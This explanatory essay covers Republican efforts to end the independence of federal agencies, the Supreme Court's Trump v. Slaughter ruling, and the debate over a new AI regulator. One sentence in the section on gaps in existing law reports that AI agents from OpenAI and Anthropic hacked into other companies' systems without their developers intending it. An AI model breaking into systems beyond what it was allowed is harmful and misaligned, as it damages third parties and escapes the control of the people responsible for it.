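# Republicans, Independent Agencies and AI Regulation in the Second Trump Administration

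## The argument that no agency should be independent of the president

The president can dismiss most senior federal officials at any time and for any reason. For more than a century, Congress made exceptions for independent agencies, which are federal bodies, usually run by a commission of several members, that it set up to work outside the president's direct control. Their work ranges from policing false advertising to setting interest rates. The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, holds that no agency exercising executive power should be independent of the president. The dispute is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but it determines who controls the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law against AI companies and others. It also bears on whether Congress should create a new AI regulator, which most leading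 Republicans oppose.

### How Congress kept agencies at a distance

The FTC shows how Congress kept an agency at a distance from the president. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, five commissioners run the agency. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and the president picks one as chair. They serve staggered seven-year terms, so a new president inherits commissioners whom a predecessor chose. No more than three may belong to the same party. Congress also added a removal protection (or for-cause protection), a law that lets the president fire an official only for stated causes. The FTC's were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which did not include disagreeing with the president. Fixed terms and party balance both depended on this protection, since a president free to fire commissioners could end a seven-year term in its first week, or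 dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

The Supreme Court approved the arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, over policy, without alleging any of the three causes. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for the lost salary. The justices ruled unanimously for the estate. They held that Congress could restrict the firing of FTC commissioners because the commission's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, rather than the purely executive work that a president must control. The Court overruled that holding in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026.

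Opponents of independent agencies usually start from unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. A paper from the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, argues that the president holds "all of the executive power". The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, quoted in the law review article *Separation of Powers*, describe a "weak" version of the theory that leaves Congress "considerable room" to design agencies, especially in financial regulation. The administration holds the strong version. Courts must decide whether the Constitution requires this degree of presidential control. Republicans also argue that such control improves government, which could be true or false whatever the Constitution requires.

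### Project 2025 and the campaign promise

The most detailed Republican plan from before Trump's return is *Mandate for Leadership*, the policy book of the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025. The conservative think tank published it in 2023. Trump disowned the project during the 2024 campaign, then gave several of its contributors senior posts. Russell Vought, who wrote the chapter on the White House, returned to run the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office.

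Vought argued that presidents do not really run the government they were elected to run. In *Executive Office of the President of the United States*, Vought wrote that a new president finds a bureaucracy "carrying out its own policy plans and preferences", and blamed this partly on a "pervasive notion" of expert independence that protects officials from scrutiny. Vought wanted the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews important rules before they are published, to review the rules of independent agencies too. Vought also wanted political appointees instead of career staff to approve the installments in which the budget office releases money to agencies. In Connecticut Public's *If Trump is reelected, the independence of federal agencies* (2023), Vought objected that major policy decisions were being made while "no one who's democratically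 elected is in charge of the shop". After the 2024 election, according to Kowatek blog's *Trump order declares independent US agencies aren't independent anymore*, Vought said, "The whole notion of an independent agency should be thrown out".

Vought's chapter cites on its first page James Madison's warning that gathering legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands is tyranny. Vought applied the warning to the modern executive branch "whether controlled by the bureaucracy or by the President", which implies that moving control from the bureaucracy to the president does not cure the problem. His answer was a president with the "boldness" to bend the bureaucracy and the "self-denial" to send power away from Washington afterwards. He also wanted Congress to take back some control over regulation by statute, but until it does, his solution depends heavily on the president's willingness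 to give up power.

Gene Hamilton, a former counselor to the attorney general, wrote the chapter on the Justice Department, which has never been an independent agency. The president can fire the attorney general at will, and any distance the department keeps from the White House is a matter of custom. Hamilton thought parts of the department no longer recognized this. As Project 2025's *The General Welfare* summarizes the chapter, the FBI "views itself as an independent agency", and Hamilton would abolish its separate legal office, with about 300 attorneys, so that it had to take legal advice from the department. Hamilton also wanted litigation decisions to be consistent with the president's agenda, according to *Trump, Project 2025 and the Dismantling of the Administrative State* (2025). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the plan, points out that Project 2025 also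 proposed to "reexamine" the limits on White House contacts with the department that presidents have generally kept since Richard Nixon's abuses.

Hamilton's main charge, though, fits poorly with the general case against independent agencies. Hamilton accused the Biden administration of using the department for "politically motivated and viewpoint-based prosecutions" of its enemies. If Hamilton is right, this happened in a department whose leaders the president could fire at any time. Presidential control did not prevent the abuse, and may have made it possible.

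The chapter on the FTC, *Federal Trade Commission* by the law professor Adam Candeub, is more about using the agency than restraining it. Candeub reported that many conservatives "quite reasonably" think the commissioners' protection from removal is unconstitutional, and judged that *Humphrey's Executor* "seems ripe for revisiting". He noted that some conservatives would leave competition law to the Justice Department alone, but argued that until the administrative state shrinks, conservatives "cannot unilaterally disarm". He wanted the FTC to investigate whether companies use environmental and diversity commitments as cover for collusion, and to act against internet platforms that sign contracts with children. The introduction to this part of the book, Project 2025's *Independent Regulatory Agencies*, likewise calls the commissions "constitutionally problematic" but says the next administration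 can make them "forces for good".

The three authors wanted control for somewhat different ends. Vought wanted agencies to regulate less and follow the White House, Hamilton wanted a chain of command inside one department, and Candeub wanted a strong regulator with conservative priorities. A president could pursue all of these at once, but treating the attack on independence as a plan to weaken regulators would misrepresent Candeub's chapter.

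Trump made the promise himself on April 14, 2023, in a video for his campaign's *Agenda47* (2023). He promised to bring agencies "such as the FCC and the FTC" back under presidential authority and to stop unelected officials from acting as a "fourth branch" of government. (The FCC, or Federal Communications Commission, regulates broadcasting and telecoms.) Specialists interviewed for Communications Daily's *Trump Pledging White House Authority Over FCC, FTC* (2023) guessed that he meant OIRA review, and thought a president had the power to impose it but would face a political fight. Former FCC officials thought the promise was more likely bluster. Trump did impose the review, in Executive Order 14215, within a month of returning to office (Federal Register, 2025).

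### Andrew Ferguson's case

The most developed version of the democratic argument comes from Andrew Ferguson, a former solicitor general of Virginia whom Trump made FTC chairman in January 2025. In February the Justice Department told Congress in a letter, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration's Position on President's Power to Remove Commission Members*, that it would stop defending removal protections for members of regulatory commissions. Ferguson immediately backed the department, writing, "Shielding powerful bureaucrats from political accountability is deeply anti-democratic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Chair Backs Undoing Commission-Firing Protections* (2025). On March 18 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The same day, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) called the removal power "necessary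 to ensure democratic accountability".

A week later Ferguson explained the reasoning in conference remarks transcribed in the Free State Foundation's *New Directions in Competition and Consumer Protection Policies* (2025). His argument starts from the FTC's power to write rules with the force of law, compel companies to hand over evidence, seek penalties and injunctions, and try cases before its own judges.

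Next, Ferguson argued that the use of that power is political. He called "farcical" the distinction that Progressives of Woodrow Wilson's era drew between politics and administration, which they saw as technical work best left to experts. His best evidence came later in the talk, when the subject was monopoly suits against large technology companies, which followed a change in politics rather than in the statute. The legal theories behind those suits had been available for years, he said, but enforcers had held back because of "political choices and ideological commitments" about when government should step in.

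If the choices are political, voters should have a say in them, and in the executive branch they get that say by electing the president. At a later event covered by The Hill, Ferguson said that "the only person in the executive branch that gets elected is the president". (Voters also elect the vice president, but on the same ticket, and the vice president has no authority over the agencies.) A president who cannot fire officials cannot supervise them, so a commissioner protected from removal is "immune from the will of the people". Ferguson calls this kind of government the deep state. A second *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), dated March 27, limits the argument to agencies that "wield substantial executive power", which would leave out a purely advisory board.

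The second step is the strong one, because the law gives the FTC wide discretion over whom to sue and for what, and people's politics affect those choices. But the conclusion goes further than the steps support. To show that politics already reaches the agencies, Ferguson pointed out that presidents choose the commissioners and Congress oversees them. Those are forms of accountability. Congress also sets the agency's budget and can rewrite its statute, and courts can strike down what it does. A commissioner with removal protection still answers to all of them, and is free only from the sitting president's threat of dismissal. Even that protection did little to limit Trump's control of the FTC. He had already picked the chair, and filling the vacant fifth seat would have given Republicans a majority with both Democrats still in place.

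The remaining complaint is about delay. After voters elect a new president, control of a commission may not change for a year or more, and at some agencies for much longer. This is a real problem, but a smaller one than rule by officials who answer to nobody.

At his 2023 confirmation hearing, however, Ferguson told senators that he would follow *Humphrey's Executor*. NOTUS's *Trump's FTC Chair Once Said He'd Follow a Court Precedent* reported this after the firings. The promise is consistent on its face with his later position, because one can think a precedent wrong and still promise to obey it until the Supreme Court overrules it, and the decision to fire was Trump's. Ferguson also argued that the ruling no longer covered the FTC because, on his reading, *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) had confined it to commissions without substantial executive power.

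But *Seila Law* was already three years old when Ferguson testified. If *Humphrey's Executor* no longer covered the FTC after that decision, his promise to follow it meant nothing for the agency he was about to join. An FTC chairman can follow *Humphrey's Executor* only by treating protected commissioners as colleagues until a court says otherwise. Ferguson locked them out of their offices, while granting that they were entitled to their day in court. His beliefs are consistent, but his conduct is hard to reconcile with his promise.

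### The case for independence, and the Republican answer

Defenders of independence first cite expertise and continuity. Congress wanted a "multimember body of experts" sheltered from "volatile political headwinds", according to *Slaughter v. Trump*, the July 2025 opinion in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Slaughter. Large cases do outlast presidents. The FTC sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2020 under Trump, continued the case under Biden and was about to try it when Ferguson spoke. But the Justice Department, which has no removal protection, also kept its 2020 suit against Google's search business going under Biden, and won the first phase at trial. Both suits survived because both parties wanted them, so they are weak evidence that removal protection provides continuity.

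On expertise, Ferguson replied that the "overwhelming majority" of FTC commissioners had been people with political experience and powerful patrons, and that Slaughter and Bedoya had spent nearly their whole careers on congressional staffs. This is a fair objection to the picture of commissioners as aloof experts, but it doesn't address the case for an independent Federal Reserve. The fired commissioners' complaint, part of the record in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), listed the central bank among the bodies with similar protections. Interest rates are as powerful and as political as anything the FTC handles, and a president facing an election has an obvious reason to want them low. Anyone who would keep the central bank independent for that reason has accepted that accountability to the president can sometimes do more harm than good.

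The better defense is that minority commissioners can read the same case files as the chair and tell the public what they think of the result. They cannot outvote the majority, so they do little to impede the president's program. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025), a Connecticut Democrat, reminded the FTC that its statute reserves two seats for other parties because Congress valued "debate and dissent", and warned that presidents of either party would use a power to fire dissenters.

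This matters most when the danger is that an agency will do someone a favor. An agency that chooses whom to sue can spare a donor by doing nothing, and outsiders will rarely learn that there was a case to bring. Slaughter said the administration feared what "opposition voices" would reveal if Trump ordered the FTC to go easy on powerful companies, and Bedoya said Trump wanted "a lapdog for his golfing buddies", according to a news story carried by TechYes. Neither offered proof of a particular favor, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because they claim that such proof would seldom come out without opposition voices on the commission. Gavil and Kovacic (2025), in *A Defense of the "For Cause" Termination Provisions*, saw a larger threat in an administration claiming full presidential authority over the entire civil service. Kovacic chaired the FTC under George W. Bush, so the defense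 of agency independence is not purely Democratic.

Republicans reply that independence never stopped the White House from influencing agencies. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, cites a House Oversight Committee report in its Slaughter brief, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), alleging "undue" Biden White House influence over the FTC under its previous chair, Lina Khan. If presidents steer the agency anyway, the reasoning goes, they should do it openly, so that voters know whom to blame. Ferguson could also point to the cases against Meta and Amazon, which the FTC was still pursuing.

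The charge of "undue" influence makes sense only if the FTC should have kept some distance from the president. If the president ought to control the agency, then Biden's influence over it was proper and the committee had nothing to expose. Voters also cannot punish a favor they never hear about.

Hans von Spakovsky, a former member of the Federal Election Commission, made the defenders' point in the chapter he wrote on that agency for Project 2025. The FEC has three members from each party and cannot act without votes from both. He urged the next president to "vigorously oppose all efforts" to give it an odd number of members, because the even split "protects against the FEC being weaponized", as Project 2025 quotes the chapter. An even split lets either party block enforcement, which suits a conservative who wants less of it, whereas the FTC's minority could only object. But his reason,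 that no party alone should be trusted with the power to choose whom to prosecute, also applies to the FTC, which regularly makes that choice about companies.

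## How presidential control became law

Trump acted on the theory before any court had accepted it. On February 18, 2025, four weeks after taking office, he signed Executive Order 14215, which set out what independent agencies had to do for the White House. A month later he fired two FTC commissioners even though a statute protected them, which tested whether members of independent agencies could refuse to comply.

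### Executive Order 14215

An executive order binds executive branch officials but cannot change a statute. The order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025) commits the government to presidential "supervision and control of the entire executive branch" and gives the White House several ways to exercise that control.

Under a 1993 order, OIRA reviewed significant rules from ordinary departments before publication. Independent agencies had to publish their regulatory plans but did not have to submit draft rules for review. Section 3 of Trump's order requires them to do so by changing the 1993 definition of "agency". The new definition covers the FTC, the FCC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, among others, and is broad enough to include similar commissions that Congress creates later.

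That April, OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark (2025), told agencies in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* to list their planned rules so that OIRA could decide which were significant. A rule qualifies if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or if it raises "novel legal or policy issues" arising from the president's priorities, among other things. Almost any rule on AI would meet the second test. General guidance to companies counts as well. OIRA then circulates the draft to White House councils and other agencies, usually for up to 90 days, and can return it for conflicting with the president's "policies and priorities". The agency may publish only the version that OIRA has cleared, and must send the draft back to OIRA if it later makes any substantive change.

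Clark's memo also restricts what commissioners can tell the public. Members of some commissions used to issue statements after voting on a rule. While a draft is with OIRA, they may now say they voted to send it there, but not what it contains, unless a statute has already made the draft public. OIRA does not share drafts under review with Congress either. After publication, anyone can ask OIRA for the version the agency first submitted and work out what changed. But a minority commissioner who thinks the White House is weakening a rule can no longer say so while there is still time to stop it.

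Two other sections reach decisions to investigate or sue a particular company, which OIRA review does not cover. Section 5 tells the budget office to adjust the installments in which agencies receive their money "by activity, function, project, or object". The office can forbid spending on a particular activity where the law allows. In principle, it could stop the money for one investigation without changing the rest of the agency's budget. Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all employees of the executive branch. A government lawyer cannot argue in court for a reading of a statute that the attorney general has rejected, unless the president or the attorney general gives permission.

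The remaining controls are more routine. Section 4 requires the budget director to set performance standards for agency heads and report to the president on how well they meet them. Section 6 requires agency chairs to consult regularly with the White House, get the budget office's clearance for their strategic plans, and create a post for a White House liaison. In his memo, Clark implemented only section 3 and promised guidance on sections 4 to 6 later.

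The order's only exception is for the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and the committee that sets interest rates, in their "conduct of monetary policy". The order still applies to the Board's supervision and regulation of banks. A new rule on how much capital banks must hold would go to OIRA, while a decision to raise interest rates would not. The order includes no constitutional justification for this distinction. If the president holds all executive power, either setting interest rates is not executive power or the principle has an exception.

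Early evidence on the review is more about its speed than its quality. Communications Daily's *Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and Cumbersome* (2025) described uncertainty at the FCC a few weeks after the process began. McGuire, of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, set up a tracker to find out how the review affects the timing of Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules. In October 2025, OIRA issued a memo on speeding up its review of deregulatory actions, according to Sidley's *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance to Accelerate*. A commission can therefore expect a faster review when it wants to drop a requirement than when it wants to add one.

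Supporters point to results such as those in Americans for Prosperity's *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, which cites budget office figures in which independent agencies led the government in reducing regulatory burdens. The group campaigns for less regulation, but the figures suggest that the agencies followed the president's program. They do not show that OIRA review was the cause, since Trump had also chosen the chairs of agencies such as the FTC. A count of burdens removed also does not measure whether the remaining rules are better.

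But the order applies only so far as is "consistent with applicable law", and in February 2025 the law still protected many commissioners from dismissal. A commissioner who defied OIRA could have made the president prove in court that the defiance was "neglect of duty". The White House could be sure of obedience only if the president could fire commissioners who disobeyed.

### The firings and the lawsuit

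Trump nominated Slaughter to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. When he fired her and Bedoya on March 18, 2025, he accused neither of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and cited his authority under the Constitution. The case therefore directly tested that authority. If he had alleged misconduct, the courts could have focused on the facts and avoided the constitutional question.

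Both commissioners sued. Bedoya later resigned, and the district court dismissed his claims as moot. In July 2025 the court ruled for Slaughter, and on September 2 a divided appeals court refused to suspend that ruling because *Humphrey's Executor* had already settled the question. The Supreme Court then suspended the ruling, which kept Slaughter out of office. It also took the unusual step of agreeing to hear the case before the appeals court had decided it (DLA Piper, 2026). The justices heard argument on December 8, 2025, and ruled for Trump by six votes to three on June 29, 2026.

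### Why the Court sided with Trump

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, began with the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. A president cannot carry out every law alone, so other officers must help. Roberts reasoned that these officers use the president's power rather than their own, and that a president who cannot fire them cannot be held responsible for what they do. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

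Roberts's main historical evidence is a 1789 debate about who could fire the secretary of foreign affairs. The House of Representatives deleted a phrase that made the secretary "removable by the President" because it might have suggested that Congress was granting the power. The replacement wording assumed the president already had it. Roberts concluded that the power comes from the Constitution and that Congress therefore cannot limit it. The Court had relied on the same debate in *Myers v. United States* (1926), when it struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent to fire a postmaster.

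The remaining precedent was *Humphrey's Executor*, in which the justices had upheld the FTC's protection because its members exercised "no part of the executive power". Roberts showed how later decisions had undone this premise. In 1976 the Court treated suing to enforce the law as an executive job, and in 1983 it said the same of writing rules under powers Congress has delegated. In 1988 it conceded that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. Today's commission sues and writes rules under some 80 statutes. Roberts called the result "not a close case". The old decision survives only in the possibility that a body with no executive power need not answer to the president.

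This part of the opinion is hard to rebut, and neither Slaughter nor the dissenters claimed that the modern FTC has no executive power. But that does not mean the president must be able to fire everyone who has such power, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent focused on that inference.

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disagreed with the Supreme Court majority, noting that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. In 1789, she argued, the House was deciding whether a president needed the Senate's consent to fire someone. No version of the bill raised the separate question of whether Congress could limit the reasons for a firing. Her argument is stronger, because the vague clause that the House adopted does not show that most members thought Congress lacked the power to set such limits. James Madison did say in the debate that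 Congress had no right to "diminish or modify" the president's removal power, and Chief Justice John Marshall later interpreted the vote as settling the matter in Madison's favor.

Sotomayor also relied on historical practice. Congress protected the members of the Interstate Commerce Commission from removal in 1887, and more than a dozen presidents since then had accepted similar bodies. Roberts replied that a popular practice can still be unconstitutional. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto, which let a single house of Congress cancel an executive decision, although Congress had written it into law nearly 300 times. Sotomayor answered that the legislative veto broke explicit rules in the Constitution about how Congress makes law, whereas no clause gives the president an unlimited power to fire officials.

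Roberts and Sotomayor also disagreed about what independence achieves. Roberts thought that an agency free of the president becomes more dependent on Congress, and quoted a 2001 article by Kagan, one of the dissenters, in support. Sotomayor replied that accountability to the president is one of several values, along with continuity and impartiality, and that Congress and the president should decide how to balance them. She warned that limits on how many members of an agency can come from one party would now lose their force, and pointed to the FTC, which by then had two members, both Republicans.

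Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the Supreme Court majority but shared some of this alarm. Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because the president did not control them. The president now controls those powers and can use several agencies against the same business. He would probably veto a bill to take the powers back, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. Gorsuch wants courts to limit how much lawmaking power Congress can give any agency. If his colleagues agree, a future AI regulator with a vague mandate could lose its powers as well as its independence.

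### What the ruling left open

Roberts declined to define the outer limits of executive power. He noted an earlier distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress. He also left undecided the status of judges on non-Article III courts, such as the Tax Court, which Congress created outside the ordinary federal judiciary. Sotomayor asked the Supreme Court majority how the ruling affected agencies that mostly decide cases, such as the National Labor Relations Board, but the majority did not answer.

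The Court also left for another case whether the rest of the FTC Act stands without the clause it struck. A company facing an FTC lawsuit could argue that the commission's powers are invalid too, because Congress would never have created so powerful a commission without making it independent. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because the Court has usually removed the invalid clause and kept the rest of the law, a practice Roberts mentioned in a footnote.

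The ruling does not directly address civil servants but "opens the door" to arguments that the president may remove them as well, according to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026).

### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while her case continued. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. Roberts wrote that the law allowed removal only "for cause", and that Cook was entitled to some explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before losing her job. The Court did not decide whether the allegation was true or whether it would justify firing her.

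The justices also upheld the protection itself, which the government had not challenged. Roberts reasoned that the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, had operated free of presidential control, and that the Federal Reserve continues their tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politics. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had voted with them against Slaughter, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Kagan had objected to treating the Fed differently from other agencies a year earlier, when the Court first did so in an interim order. According to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025), she wrote that the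 Fed's independence rests on the "same constitutional and analytic foundations" as that of other agencies.

The Federal Reserve exception is narrow because the Court based it on the history of monetary policy. That history does not support protecting officials who use unrelated powers, so Congress could not safely protect an AI regulator by placing it inside the Fed. Even some of the Fed's current powers fit the history poorly. Sotomayor noted that it can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, which the early banks could not. An AI regulator would also have trouble finding a precedent from the founding era, which the Congressional Research Service suggests courts may look for when they judge other agencies.

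### A hypothetical AI commission

Suppose Congress creates a five-member commission to license frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Its members serve staggered seven-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the president may fire them only for cause. They write safety standards, grant or refuse licenses, and sue companies that release a model without one.

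| Feature | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only for cause | Lost | Writing binding rules and suing companies are executive powers |
| Fixed terms and party limit | Survive on paper | The president can fire members early and leave their seats empty |
| Senate confirmation | Survives | The Senate can reject a nominee but cannot make the president keep a member |
| Issuing rules without White House approval | Lost while the order stands | OIRA reviews significant rules |
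| Control over spending and legal positions | Largely lost while the order stands | Sections 5 and 7 give the White House the last word, within the law |
| A legal duty to publish draft rules | Probably survives | Clark's guidance makes room for disclosure that a statute requires |
| Job protection for career staff | Undecided | The Court did not address it |
| A separate court for license appeals, with protected judges | Undecided | The Court set aside bodies such as the Tax Court |
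| Licensing power, if a court strikes the removal clause | Undecided | The Court has usually kept the rest of a statute, but did not rule on this |

Suppose the commission wants developers to prove that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon. It sends the draft standard to OIRA, where other departments comment in private. If OIRA returns the draft as contrary to the president's priorities, the members can revise or drop it. If they try to publish it anyway, the president could fire them immediately.

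A decision about one company's license would not normally go to OIRA, but the president could still tell the chair to approve a supporter's model or delay a critic's, and could dismiss any member who objected. Public hearings, written reasons and appeals to ordinary courts would make this harder to hide. Congress can require all three without limiting the president's power to fire anyone.

A later president could repeal the order and promise to leave the commission alone, but could not hold the next president to that promise. The ruling would remain in force unless the Court overruled it or the country amended the Constitution. Congress would therefore have to decide whether it still wanted the commission if any future president could control it.

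A body that only tested models and advised Congress would have a better chance of keeping its removal protection. Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". But the boundary is uncertain. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the bodies the ruling may affect. A testing body would be more likely to lose its protection if it could force companies to hand over their models, and more likely still if a failed test automatically blocked a release.

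Congress could reduce the risk by placing the testers in the legislative branch, alongside its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which Clark's guidance lists as outside the order. The center that already tests AI models for the government is part of the Commerce Department, which answers to the president. Testers who worked for Congress could publish an unwelcome result without White House approval, but they could not stop a company from releasing the model.

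## The argument against a new AI regulator, and the Republicans who differ

Most leading Republicans oppose a new AI regulator even if its members would answer to the president. They expect it to slow American companies and protect the largest from competition. The White House's National Policy Framework for AI (2026) asks Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry standards instead of creating a new rulemaking body. The leading advocate of this view in Congress is Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles many technology bills.

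### Ted Cruz's case

Cruz wants the government to treat AI as it treated the internet in the 1990s. In a 2024 Wall Street Journal op-ed with former senator Phil Gramm, and again at a Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, he credited America's lead online to the light regulation of the Clinton years. A company could open an online shop without a federal agency's permission, and courts and existing agencies dealt with any fraud afterwards. He said Europe regulated more heavily and fell behind.

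The comparison shows that a country can build a leading industry without a dedicated regulator. It is weaker evidence that light regulation caused the lead, because the United States also had abundant venture capital and a head start from government-funded research. Cruz now wants to correct some of the results. He is a lead sponsor of a bill to keep children under 13 off social media. He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, also wrote the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. In both cases he waited for a specific harm and then legislated against it. That approach is reasonable when the country can absorb the harm while Congress writes a law, but much less reasonable when the harm is a biological weapon.

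Cruz also warns that heavy regulation would favor large incumbents. Compliance costs are harder for a startup to bear than for Google, and a big company can afford to lobby the regulator for rules that suit it. The best evidence for this came in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency to license the most powerful models. But when Cruz asked him two years later about requiring government approval before a model is released, Altman called the idea "disastrous". If licensing mainly protected incumbents, OpenAI would have had good reason to keep asking for it. Congress could also limit the rules to frontier models, which few startups can afford to train.

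His third argument is that delay would help China. How much it would help depends on the length of the delay. A bill that Cruz blocked in September 2026 would delay each model by about six weeks, which matters to companies that release several models a year. But China also regulates AI, and requires companies to register public generative AI services with its regulators.

Finally, Cruz argues that existing law covers people who build or use AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, makes the best version of this argument when he says it is easier to teach the Food and Drug Administration about AI than to teach a new agency everything the FDA knows about patient safety. This is convincing for AI in a medical device or a bank, but less so for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no particular industry until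 someone puts it to use.

Recent incidents show a gap in existing law. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, so it fits poorly when nobody at the developer intended the break-in. The victims might be able to sue, but only after the damage is done.

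### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz's own bill, the SANDBOX Act, which he introduced in September 2025, would loosen existing rules. It would create a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that temporarily waives some rules for a company so that it can test a product under supervision.

A company that develops or uses AI would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and name the federal rules it wanted waived or changed. It would have to describe the expected benefits, the risks to health, safety and consumers, and its plan for reducing those risks. The office would send the request to the agencies responsible for the rules, which would have 90 days to decide. If an agency did not respond in time, the office could presume that it consented. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency. Each waiver would last two years, and the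 company could renew it up to four times, for up to ten years. The company would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The office would also report to Congress on the waivers and recommend rules to amend or repeal, and Congress could consider those recommendations under a fast-track procedure.

The appeal gives the White House the final decision about a specific company, while competitors without a waiver must still obey the rule. A president could use this to reward a supporter, and defenders of independent agencies raise the same danger about enforcement. The bill would also do little about frontier models, because a sandbox can only waive existing rules, and few federal rules govern how companies train or release such models. It would mainly affect heavily regulated fields such as medicine and finance.

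The SANDBOX Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. By September 2026, Cruz had accepted that some new law might be necessary. He said that month that he was working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

He made the remark while blocking a rival bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, so a single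 senator could stop it.

Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. The board would have sat in a department that the president controls, whereas federal judges with life tenure are among the few decision-makers a president still cannot fire after *Trump v. Slaughter*. By preferring a role for judges, Cruz has accepted that some AI decisions should be outside the president's control.

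### The AI Action Plan and the states

The administration set out its approach in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which lists more than 90 actions and divides them among existing bodies. Under the plan, the science office asks businesses which federal rules hold AI back, and the budget office works with agencies to revise or repeal them. The Commerce Department tests models for national security risks and enforces export controls on chips. The Department of Homeland Security sets up a center for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats, and the FTC reviews its past AI cases. Agencies such as the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission can open regulatory sandboxes in their own fields.

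This division gives each task to people who know the field, but none of these bodies is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. State legislatures had begun to write their own rules, and many Republicans wanted Congress to stop them through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Cruz rewrote it for the Senate, tying it to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it because she thought it would still endanger state protections for children and musicians. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep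 it.

The opposition was smaller than the vote count suggests, since Cruz and other supporters of the suspension voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. But the governors and Blackburn did object to suspending state laws before Congress had written anything to replace them. Trump turned to executive action against state AI laws in December 2025, and the administration still wants Congress to override many of them.

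### Voluntary checks in 2026

The White House moved toward some oversight of frontier models because of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and that appeared to be very good at finding security flaws in software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on May 21 but canceled the ceremony because he thought the text might make America lose its lead over China. On June 2 he signed a version that requests 30 days of early access to models. Earlier drafts had requested 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

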